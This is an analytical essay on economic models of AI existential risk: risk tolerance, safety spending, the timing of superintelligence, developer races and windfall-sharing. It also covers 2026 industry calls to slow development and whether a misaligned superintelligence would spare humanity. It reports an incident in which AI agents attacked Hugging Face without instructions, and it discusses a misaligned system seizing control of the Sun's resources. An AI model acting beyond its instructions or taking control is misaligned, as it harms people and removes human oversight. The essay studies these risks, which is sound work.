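| 2 | 1.57 | 4% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

*The first two columns of results assume 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent hazard rate. The last two use γ = 1.01 in the top row.*

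Giving more weight to the distant future widens the gap between the risk worth taking for consumption alone and the risk worth taking when AI also reduces mortality. In one of Jones's examples, the risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls to 3.1 per cent with γ = 2, because more is at stake. If AI also halves mortality, it rises above 90 per cent. The 90 per cent figure partly reflects an assumption that births continue at the same rate, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. When Jones instead fixes the number of births and the length of a life, a planner maximising total wellbeing would accept a 50 per cent risk to double everyone's lifespan.

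He notes that his calculations leave out the possibility that safety work reduces the risk, in which case it could be best to wait. He also notes that the model treats a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and if they are right, the acceptable risks should be lower.

### Why a richer society would tighten its rules

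In Jones's first model, society can only use the AI or switch it off. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, add a choice about how strictly to regulate. Let A be the level of technology and x the share of its potential that policy allows people to use, so a lower x means stricter policy. Consumption is

C = Ax,

and the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄A^α x^β.

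Here δ̄ is a constant, α measures how quickly technology adds to the danger, and β how strongly the danger responds to policy.

If α = 1 and β = 2, a 100-fold improvement in technology raises both consumption and the hazard rate 100-fold when policy stays the same. To keep the hazard rate constant, x² must fall to 0.01, so x must fall to 0.1. People then forgo nine-tenths of the consumption their technology allows, but they still consume ten times as much as before.

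Holding the hazard rate steady is not enough to keep humanity alive for long. A constant hazard of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe over a thousand years. Society has to tighten policy faster than technology adds to the danger, and the model gives people a reason to do so as they grow richer. If they relax policy by 1 per cent, they consume 1 per cent more, but the hazard rate rises by β per cent. Let V be the value of the future, measured in wellbeing. The gain and the loss balance when

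δ = C^(1−γ)/(βV).

If γ is above 1, the optimal hazard rate falls as consumption rises. For example, if γ = 2 and V is treated as fixed, society should respond to a 1,000-fold improvement in technology by cutting x to a hundredth of its former level. Consumption then rises tenfold and the hazard rate falls to a tenth of what it was.

In a poor society, extra consumption matters so much that people should use their technology to the full, and the hazard rate rises as the technology improves. They become rich enough to give up consumption for safety only later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the years in between a "time of perils". Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that they think this period may include the present.

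This supports half of the affordability claim. Safety does become easier to afford, because a society with better technology can give up most of what it could produce and still live far better than before. But the hazard rate falls only because people spend the wealth on stricter constraints. If they took abundance as a reason to relax those constraints, the world would be more dangerous under the same equations.

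### Whether faster growth could reduce total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that speeding up technology can make humanity safer in the long run. Suppose society has reached the stage at which it tightens policy optimally. In the example with γ = 2, the hazard rate is then inversely proportional to the cube root of A. If the hazard rate starts at 0.1 per cent a year and technology improves by 2 per cent a year, the total risk over the whole future is about 14 per cent. At 4 per cent a year, society spends half as long at each level of danger, and the total risk falls to about 7 per cent.

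This is a serious argument against slowing technology down, but it holds only under several conditions. One is that the danger comes from living with a technology rather than from introducing it. The length of exposure matters for nuclear weapons because a nuclear war could start in any year that they exist. If the main danger is that a new AI system will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, then a faster society introduces the same systems in less time. Its total risk doesn't fall, and will probably rise if developers have less time to test each system.

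Policy must also keep pace with technology. Suppose legislators take ten years to change the rules, and the hazard rate rises in proportion to technology during that time. If technology grows by 2 per cent a year, the hazard rate rises by 22 per cent before the rules change. At 20 per cent a year, it rises about sixfold.

Constraints also have to be effective enough. If α were 2 and β were 1, a 100-fold improvement in technology would force society to cut x to a ten-thousandth of its old level to hold the hazard rate steady. Consumption would then fall to a hundredth of its old level, leaving people worse off than they were without the improvement. Lastly, a single planner makes every decision in these models, so they leave out the possibility that a developer relaxes its safeguards to keep pace with a rival.

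The first two conditions look doubtful for AI. Many of the dangers that worry developers arise when they train or release a new model, and models have recently changed much faster than the law. The argument for acceleration seems more convincing for technologies that reduce existing dangers, such as vaccines, than for AI as a whole.

### How much to spend on safety

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI development goes ahead and asks how much of its income a society should spend on reducing the risk. He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up about 4 per cent of national income in lost economic activity in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than average annual income.

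What people would pay to remove a risk is more than they should actually spend, because money may buy little safety. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the best policy satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × L.

Here δ is the chance of extinction, L is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones puts L at 180 and suggests 1 per cent for δ and 0.01 for η as cautious figures. Their product is 1.8 per cent, so society should spend nearly 2 per cent of its income on reducing the risk from AI.

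Jones's fuller model assumes that spending can reduce only part of the risk. In the main case, the risk over the next decade is 1 per cent, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. Spending a whole year's national income would eliminate half of that removable part. The optimal spending is then 15.8 per cent of income every year for ten years, or 8.3 per cent if the risk is only 0.5 per cent. Jones also tries many random combinations of assumptions, and the average optimal spending is above 8 per cent. He gives no weight to future generations in any of these results. In a survey of AI researchers that he cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, well above the risk in his main case.

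By the same equations, if income doubled while the danger and the effectiveness of each dollar stayed the same, the best share to spend would rise from 15.8 to about 18 per cent in the main case and from 8.3 to about 13 per cent in the milder one. A richer society should thus spend a larger share of its income, because consumption matters less to it while survival matters just as much.

The argument is weakest on the effectiveness of spending, for which Jones has no direct evidence. If the danger is small and money does little to reduce it, the best amount to spend can be zero. He is more convincing when he argues that a society that values lives as American agencies do is probably spending too little. For a fuller treatment of the tradeoff, he cites *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), which uses the AI industry's shorthand for the probability of catastrophe.

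### Bostrom's case for speed

The most careful argument for building superintelligence soon also rests on longer lives, the exception in Jones's first paper. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting also costs lives. Unlike Andreessen, Bostrom tries to weigh those deaths against the risk.

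He considers only the interests of people alive now and sets future generations aside. The average person, he assumes, has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it fails, everybody dies at once. With p as the chance of failure, launching it raises life expectancy whenever

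(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any p below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33 per cent. If it would also make life twice as good, the limit is 67 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure answers a narrow question, because it compares launching now with never launching at all. Bostrom goes on to allow for a delay, during which safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of failure. People alive today live longest on average if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

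(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the launch should wait until it is about 19 per cent. That means waiting eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and more than nine years if it starts at 50 per cent. If the risk halves every year, the launch should wait until it is about 3 per cent. Faster safety research therefore justifies a much stricter standard. When research makes almost no progress, waiting gains little, and the best choice is often to launch even at a very high risk.

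Bostrom then adds three refinements. He discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good, and values each extra year of life a little less than the one before. The last refinement uses a γ of 0.26, which isn't directly comparable with Jones's values because it applies to a person's whole lifespan rather than to yearly consumption. The table gives some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with the risk at launch in brackets.

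| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none (5%) | 4 days (20%) | 4.4 years (48%) | 31.7 years (58%) |
| 10% | none (5%) | 1.1 years (18%) | 8.4 years (21%) | 12.5 years (21%) |
| 50% | 4.4 months (4%) | 2.3 years (4%) | 3.6 years (4%) | 4.2 years (4%) |

The best time to launch superintelligence depends little on how good life would be afterwards. With the 3 per cent discount rate and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, launching immediately is never best if the risk starts above about 34 per cent, even if success would bring an infinitely good life. The prospect of a better life makes people more eager to have it soon, but also more careful not to lose the chance of it. Bostrom's argument for haste therefore depends much more on death rates than on material abundance.

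Bostrom also advises a pause. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work), because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety improves by 10 per cent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. Developers should then pause for about four months before full deployment if a launch today would carry a 20 per cent risk, and for 1.3 years if it would carry a 50 per cent risk.

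If developers could also speed up the arrival of AGI, the best plan in the 20 per cent case would be to reach it at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would. Bostrom's motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version of the model, where tests give some information about how dangerous the system is, developers do better to base the launch date on the results than to fix a pause in advance, but only if they are willing to hold back a system that fails. The strongest case for haste therefore still includes testing and a constraint on release.

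Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want advanced AI launched earlier than people who are young and comfortable. Someone with a year to live gains nothing from a system that arrives in ten years. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the case for speed becomes stronger, and wealthy supporters of a long pause should justify the delay to them.

Better medicine would instead weaken the main reason for rushing to build superintelligence. Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years to build it, since most people could still expect to be alive. Narrower AI systems might help to produce this form of abundance.

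Bostrom also says a pause could do harm by coming too early, driving research into military programmes or less careful countries, or becoming a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and give up some of its lead, since the pause ends automatically when a rival catches up, but he notes that any lead is now only a few months. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks resembles this, but it came before training, and Bostrom expects a pause to achieve most before deployment. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

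### Objections to the surgery analogy

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that this disclaimer is inadequate, because Bostrom can defend a reckless conclusion as a mere calculation while policymakers read it as advice. He objects first that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish. He also argues that Bostrom counts how long and how well people live but ignores most of what they want. For example, someone may care about humanity's future, or may refuse to trade a large near-term risk of death for a chance of living a thousand years.

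Accounting for the objection about future generations greatly changes the numbers. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. People who care only about their own lifespan should wait eight months and launch at a risk of about 19 per cent. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait nearly 11 years, when the risk would be about 6 per cent.

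Now suppose that only humanity's survival matters, and that without superintelligence the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1 per cent a year. Waiting becomes far less dangerous, because individual deaths do not end humanity. If a successful launch removed those other dangers, the best delay would be about 29 years, and the risk at launch would be a little under 1 per cent. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays could be best from this impersonal point of view.

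In replies to other critics, Bostrom has said he does not claim that the focus on existing people is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a sound moral view, and that philosophers can usefully work out what each part implies before combining them. He has also pointed out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations, so his assumption is closer to ordinary politics than concern for every possible future person is.

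These replies justify doing the calculation, and people who are dying now have a claim that advocates of caution often neglect. But governments store nuclear waste with future centuries in mind, and few voters would call extinction acceptable as long as people alive today did well on average. If the best delay grows from eight months to nearly 11 years when people care even moderately about future generations, the calculation is a weak basis for moving quickly.

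The calculation also leaves out how deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that p can stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch. Under the simple rule, a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of people would count as an improvement if the remaining 4 per cent lived for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Most people would regard that as mass murder. They may feel less strongly about a gamble in which everyone faces the same odds, but the example shows that a higher average isn't enough to justify a launch.

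Häggström's last objection is that surgeons need the patient's consent, and he thinks a developer should likewise have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before it launches superintelligence. He complains that Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. Nobody has a ready way to obtain even a majority's consent. Still, people differ in age, health and tolerance for risk, so there is no single set of interests that a developer could calculate and act on. Someone has to decide whose balance of risk and benefit to accept, and without oversight that would be the company that owns the system.

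## Models of competition between developers and between states

Several companies and at least two governments are trying to build more advanced AI systems, with no single planner setting the pace. Each may cut its own testing short for fear that a rival will get there first. Abundance could remove this pressure. If AI creates enough wealth, each rival may gain more from a safe share of it than from a dangerous attempt to win.

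### Sharing a much larger total

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in a 2018 talk that enough growth in resources would reduce the incentive to fight over them, and he developed the argument in an article, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). When resources are fixed, one side can gain only what the other loses, but growth allows both to gain, which economists call a Pareto improvement. Drexler calls a future in which almost everyone is better off and almost no one worse off "Paretotopian". He concedes that growth of 50 per cent would not end rivalry, because taking 90 per cent of the total would still be worth a fight. But he argues that after thousandfold growth, a fair share would give each side so much that the extra gain from a larger share would look small by comparison.

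Suppose two rivals hold 1 unit of resources each, and AI can raise the total to 2,000. Let the utility of each be the natural logarithm of its resources, as in Jones's case with γ = 1. An equal share of 1,000 units is worth 6.9. A rival that fights and wins takes 1,999 units, worth 7.6, while the loser keeps 1 unit, worth 0. If p is the chance of winning, fighting pays only when

p × 7.6 > 6.9,

so p must be above about 91 per cent. The rivals' true chances cannot add up to more than 100 per cent, so both would choose to fight only if at least one badly misjudged the odds. The danger of the contest also matters. If it had more than a 9 per cent chance of leaving both sides no better off than today, even a certain winner would do better to share.

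If utility is linear, so that 2,000 units are worth twice as much as 1,000, the threshold is 50 per cent. Slight overconfidence on both sides is then enough to start a contest, however much the total grows.

| Total after growth (2 today) | Chance of winning needed, logarithmic utility | Chance of winning needed, linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 50% |
| 20 | 78% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 91% | 50% |
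| 2 million | 95% | 50% |

With logarithmic utility, growth deters fighting only because the loser misses out on more. It does not reduce the advantage of winning over sharing, since doubling one's resources adds 0.7 to utility at any scale. If the loser always gets a tenth of the total, the chance of winning needed to justify fighting is 73 per cent whether the total is 2 or 2,000. If AI made everyone rich regardless of who won, as Musk predicts, rivals would therefore have less reason to avoid a contest than if the loser got nothing.

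Drexler thinks real preferences flatten out faster than a logarithm. He notes that most people would be far keener to go from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million. This strengthens his case about personal consumption. With γ = 2, the threshold in the example rises above 99.9 per cent.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, apply the argument to the United States and China. They expect AI systems doing research to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. By default, they think, the two states would compete for a larger share of the world's resources and perhaps sabotage each other. But a smaller share of an enormous total could be more than either should expect to gain by competing. They conclude that both states would have reason to cooperate if doing so led safely to abundance and their leaders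 knew what was coming.

Growth from advanced AI could also make competition worse. If a dangerous technology speeds up growth, countries that skip precautions will pull ahead, and more careful countries may lower their standards to keep up. Growth can also create new resources to seize. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, for example, that other star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, so whoever reached them first could keep them indefinitely. More resources to divide therefore make an agreement more valuable, but they can also increase the advantage of moving first.

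### How a race lowers safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

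A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. That would give the follower an expected payoff of about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. Overtaking therefore pays whenever s is above Δ/e. To stay ahead, the leader keeps its safety level at

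s = Δ/e,

or at 1 if Δ is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can afford to be completely safe.

Sharing lowers enmity because the loser no longer loses everything. The table shows this effect in the 2,000-unit example, again with logarithmic utility. It uses the extreme assumption that both teams think keeping only today's 1 unit is as bad as a disaster.

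| What the loser receives | Enmity | Safety level of a leader who is ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1% of the total | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 10% of the total | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| 25% of the total | 0.15 | 1 |

Even a quite unequal division can therefore make the race safe. A larger prize does not make the race safer by itself. If the value of winning and the value of a rival's success both rise tenfold, the follower compares 10(s − Δ) with 10(1 − e)s. The tens cancel, so the leader chooses the same safety level as before.

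Abundance would make this race more dangerous unless the teams expected to share it. Suppose a team at first values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 0.5, so that enmity is 0.5. If abundance raises the value of its own success to 10 and the winner keeps the whole increase, a rival's success is still worth 0.5 to the team. Enmity then rises to 0.95, and the safety level of a leader with the same lead of 0.2 falls from 0.4 to 0.21.

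The risk also depends on the number of teams and what they know about one another. If two teams' capabilities each fall at random between 0 and 2, and enmity is 0.5, the average risk of disaster is 23 per cent. With five teams it is 45 per cent, because the two best are usually closer together. With two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the risk is zero. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that knowledge of rivals' progress can be harmful, since a leader that sees a competitor close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

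The model treats AI development as a single race with one winner, but companies release new AI systems every few months and can learn from one another's failures. It also assumes that teams know how dangerous their shortcuts are. A team that underestimates the danger would take more risk than the model predicts, even if sharing had greatly reduced its wish to win.

### Cheaper computing power

Computing power is one of the main costs of building AI, and of making it safe. If it became very cheap, a developer could run more tests on each model, but its rivals could also train stronger models. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask which effect is larger. In their model each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's performance p and safety s are

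p = BX_p^β and s = AX_s^α p^(−θ),

where X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power spent on each. A and B are constants, and α and β measure how quickly extra computing power improves safety and performance. The parameter θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable, so it represents the safety tax. Here s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80 per cent chance.

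If computing power becomes cheap enough that a developer uses ten times as much for both purposes, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 10^(α − θβ). For example, take α and β to be 0.5 and the initial odds to be 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. That chance rises to about 88 per cent if θ is 0.5. If θ is 1.5, it falls to about 69 per cent, even though the developer uses ten times as much computing power for safety.

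Developers in the full model can also change how they divide their computing power, but the condition stays the same. When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if θ is above α/β and less likely if θ is below it. Jensen and colleagues found this by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values, but did not prove it.

Under the formula for developers' payoffs, if the prize for winning and the loss from a disaster both rise tenfold, developers behave exactly as they would if computing power cost a tenth as much. When capable systems are hard to make safe, the expectation of abundance can therefore increase the danger, just as cheaper computing power can.

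Nobody has a reliable estimate of θ for today's systems. Researchers found in 2022 that helpful language models and harmless ones improved at a similar rate as they grew larger, and Jensen and colleagues take this as a sign that cheaper inputs could improve safety. But those models mostly answered questions, so the finding is weak evidence about systems that work for hours on their own, attack computer networks or help to design their successors.

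Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy for only one developer's computing power can make a disaster as unlikely as desired, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy can intensify the race and make a disaster more likely. The result assumes that the prize is the same however capable the winning system is. People who expect abundance think a more capable system would be worth far more, so a developer without rivals might still hurry. It would also hold a great deal of power, which is a reason for more oversight even if its systems were safe.

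### A promise to give away the winnings

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose a way to make sharing binding. AI companies would promise, before any of them had a serious prospect of enormous profits, to donate part of such profits for the benefit of humanity. The share would rise with the size of a company's profits relative to the world economy:

- nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output
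- 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output
- 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent of world output
- 50 per cent of anything above that.

In one example, a company that has promised to give away part of any extremely large profit earns $5 trillion in a year when the world produces $268 trillion. It owes about $488 billion, nearly 10 per cent of its profit. For a company with a 1 per cent chance of ever earning that much, the promise would cost about $650 million in today's terms, compared with the $447 million that the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The cost is low because the company will probably never have to pay.

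O'Keefe and colleagues wanted mainly to reduce inequality and help people who lose their jobs. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show that such a promise could also make a race safer, by adding it to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Let w measure how bad the companies think it is for the whole prize to go to good causes, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Enmity then falls from e to

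e(1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

Suppose enmity (e) is 0.5, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and w is 0.2. Without a promise to share the prize, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and its expected payoff is also 0.4. If it promises to give away about 65 per cent of the prize, enmity falls to 0.2 and the leader can be completely safe. Its expected payoff rises to 0.87 because, without the promise, a disaster would probably destroy the prize.

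The original brackets would raise safety much less. A company that owed 10 per cent of its profits, as in the $5 trillion example, would raise its safety level only from 0.40 to 0.43. If its profits reached half of world output, it would owe 44 per cent of them, and its safety level would be 0.65. O'Keefe and colleagues kept the obligation modest so that companies would sign, but a clause meant to slow a race would have to take a much larger share of profits.

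Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to join the agreement when the race is more dangerous, and that they usually still want to take part after they learn who is ahead. The researchers suggest that the agreement take effect only if every competitor signs. This prevents one company from giving money away while another keeps its winnings, but it lets a single refusal block the agreement. The result also depends on w, the value a company places on donations. If w is low, the company has no reason to join, however much safer the race would become.

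### Conditions for a bargain

Rivals will prefer sharing only if they believe the winner will share. In the example with 2,000 units, suppose a rival has an even chance of winning a contest, and a broken promise would leave it with 1 unit. With logarithmic utility, it should accept the bargain only if it thinks the winner is at least 55 per cent likely to keep its word. With linear utility, it would need to be certain.

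A developer that won the race would have less reason to share its gains after winning than before. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies might escape their promises to share through contractual loopholes, clever accounting or refusal. Bova and colleagues add that a company with enormous profits might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Courts and auditors would need the means to enforce the promises against such a company. Abundance that comes from sharing would therefore depend on accountability rules, so it couldn't be a reason to abolish them.

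AI could also make promises easier to keep. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that nearly every major country would prefer a world without biological weapons, but that states struggle to check whether others comply. Better monitoring could solve part of this problem. AI negotiators could examine each side's secrets, report only the agreed terms and then delete the rest. Rivals would have to trust these systems and would need them before the race was over. MacAskill and Moorhouse think countries must work on agreements to share power before AI progress accelerates.

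The bargain also depends on rivals having goals with diminishing returns. A company may not have such goals, because its shareholders' gains rise roughly in proportion to its profits. Governments often compete over security, where a rival's gain can threaten even a country that is growing richer. Drexler admits that the desire for power over others remains "problematic". He believes that good defences could keep countries safe even when some have far more resources than others, but he does not argue for this claim in his article. This is a large gap in his argument, because countries with strong defences would have much less to fear from a rival's victory.

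Timing also weakens the argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, expect people to demand more safety as they grow richer. They also want society to gain as much wealth from AI as possible before it poses catastrophic risks. If the dangerous systems come first, developers will make the riskiest decisions in a world that is not yet rich. Drexler's argument requires only the prospect of abundance, but leaders have to believe in it beforehand and treat the future as one large choice. He points out that a series of small decisions is different. AI companies usually face small decisions, such as whether to release the next model a month before a competitor.

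### Calls to slow down in 2026

Drexler's argument depends on people who foresee enormous gains, and the heads of AI companies are among the most confident that those gains will come. Their conduct in 2026 is therefore a partial test of whether expecting abundance makes competitors careful.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI could create "a world of abundance" but that companies must slow the pace at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He wrote that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom" and make the risks worse. He proposed three steps, none of which commits a company to share its gains: companies would admit independent evaluators,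 companies and governments in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) described an opposing "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He hopes that safety helps a company compete, which in the model by Jensen and colleagues would mean that θ is low or even negative. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he still wants compulsory rules, because a single company that ignored voluntary standards could endanger the public.

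Other developers voiced agreement. Altman said that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk endorsed the call to slow down, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Companies were still raising money to go faster. Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to expand its infrastructure and development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

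These statements come from interested parties. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for it to slow down. Karpf agrees that competition for market share and investors' money is likely to produce the worst outcomes, which is why he does not want the industry to regulate itself. A slower pace could suit the company in front, but that motive explains less about Altman, whose company was trying to catch up, and nothing about employees with no lead to protect, some of whom have also voiced alarm. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream when he resigned.

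The voluntary measures are small compared with the danger the companies describe. Anthropic's own waiting period for new models is 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. Over six generations of models, a 14-day wait would add only 84 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei offers to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop.

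Another, more sympathetic explanation for the short wait is that Anthropic's rivals are only a few months behind. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer with a small lead has little room to take precautions on its own. Anthropic could accept a longer delay if a law bound its competitors too. This is consistent with Amodei's request for legislation, though it doesn't show that he would accept every rule that safety required. Investors did not seem alarmed by the measures he announced in November, including the delay to the next model's training. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters as reporting that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. This is weak evidence, from one morning's trading, that a short delay need not cost a leading company much.

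Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes a different objection to the race to the top in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence other companies, which also encourages them to race towards superintelligence. He believes even the best company's standards are too low, so the others will copy inadequate safeguards while they all move faster. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, want to end this competition with a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

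Embedded evaluators could help companies trust one another by checking that each follows its safety practices. They might also reveal how close the competitors are in capability, and in the race model that knowledge could increase the pressure to skimp on safety. Evaluators could reduce this danger by publishing their safety findings and keeping capability details confidential.

Enmity between states looks harder to reduce. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to protect America's lead over China. Alberto writes that President Trump rejected the September call, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times described the call as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Both governments seem to think that a rival's victory would be a heavy loss however rich the world became. They have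 nonetheless begun to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which only requires them to recognise that some accidents would hurt both of them, not to agree on how to divide the gains.

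## Whether an AI system with ample resources would leave people alone

Human rivals can settle for a share of the gains partly because most people benefit little from having more past some point. This may not be true of an AI system. If a misaligned system became far stronger than people, like Hart's strong men, its treatment of them would depend on what it wanted and what it would lose by sparing them. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development argue that it would lose almost nothing, because the solar system holds so much more energy and matter than Earth. If they are right, abundance would protect people even from a system whose goals nobody had checked.

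### A small share of the Sun

A planet of radius r at distance d from the Sun intercepts a share (r/2d)² of the Sun's output. Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 million kilometres, so its share is roughly 4.5 parts in ten billion. A system that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that share. If the collectors could not move aside as Earth went round, the system would have to keep a ring clear along the whole orbit, and would still lose only about 4 parts in 100,000.

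Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts the figure but rejects the conclusion. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he applies the same fraction to the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, and gets about $77. Arnault would never miss that sum, but he doesn't give it to whoever asks. He might spend it on something he wanted, but he would do so mainly because he wanted the thing, not because he is rich.

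Yudkowsky adds that a system that cared about people would not need a large solar system to spare them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, around five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

The figure also applies only if the system already controls the Sun's output. A system that had not yet left Earth would draw on the same power stations as everyone else, and people could switch it off. Leaving them in charge at that stage might keep it from achieving any of its goals. Sparing people would become a minor sacrifice only after the system had taken control, which is the event people most need to prevent.

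A system might use the Sun's matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains most of the matter within four light-years of Earth. A system might take the Sun apart for material to build computers, and people would then survive only if the system lit and warmed Earth by some other means.

### What trade can and cannot guarantee

People might hope to trade their work for sunlight. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything, a result called comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system can produce 100 engineering designs or 200 contracts in an hour, while a person can produce 1 design or 10 contracts. If the person writes 10 contracts, the system saves a twentieth of an hour, in which it can make 5 designs. If it gave the person 3 of those designs in return, both would be better off.

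Now suppose that the energy needed to keep the person alive for that hour could run the system for a tenth of an hour, long enough to make 10 designs. The system gains at most 5 designs by trading but 10 by taking the energy. Ricardo's argument assumes that both parties survive and keep what they own. Yudkowsky observes that horses still went to the glue factory once there were cars, because a horse's work was not always worth its hay.

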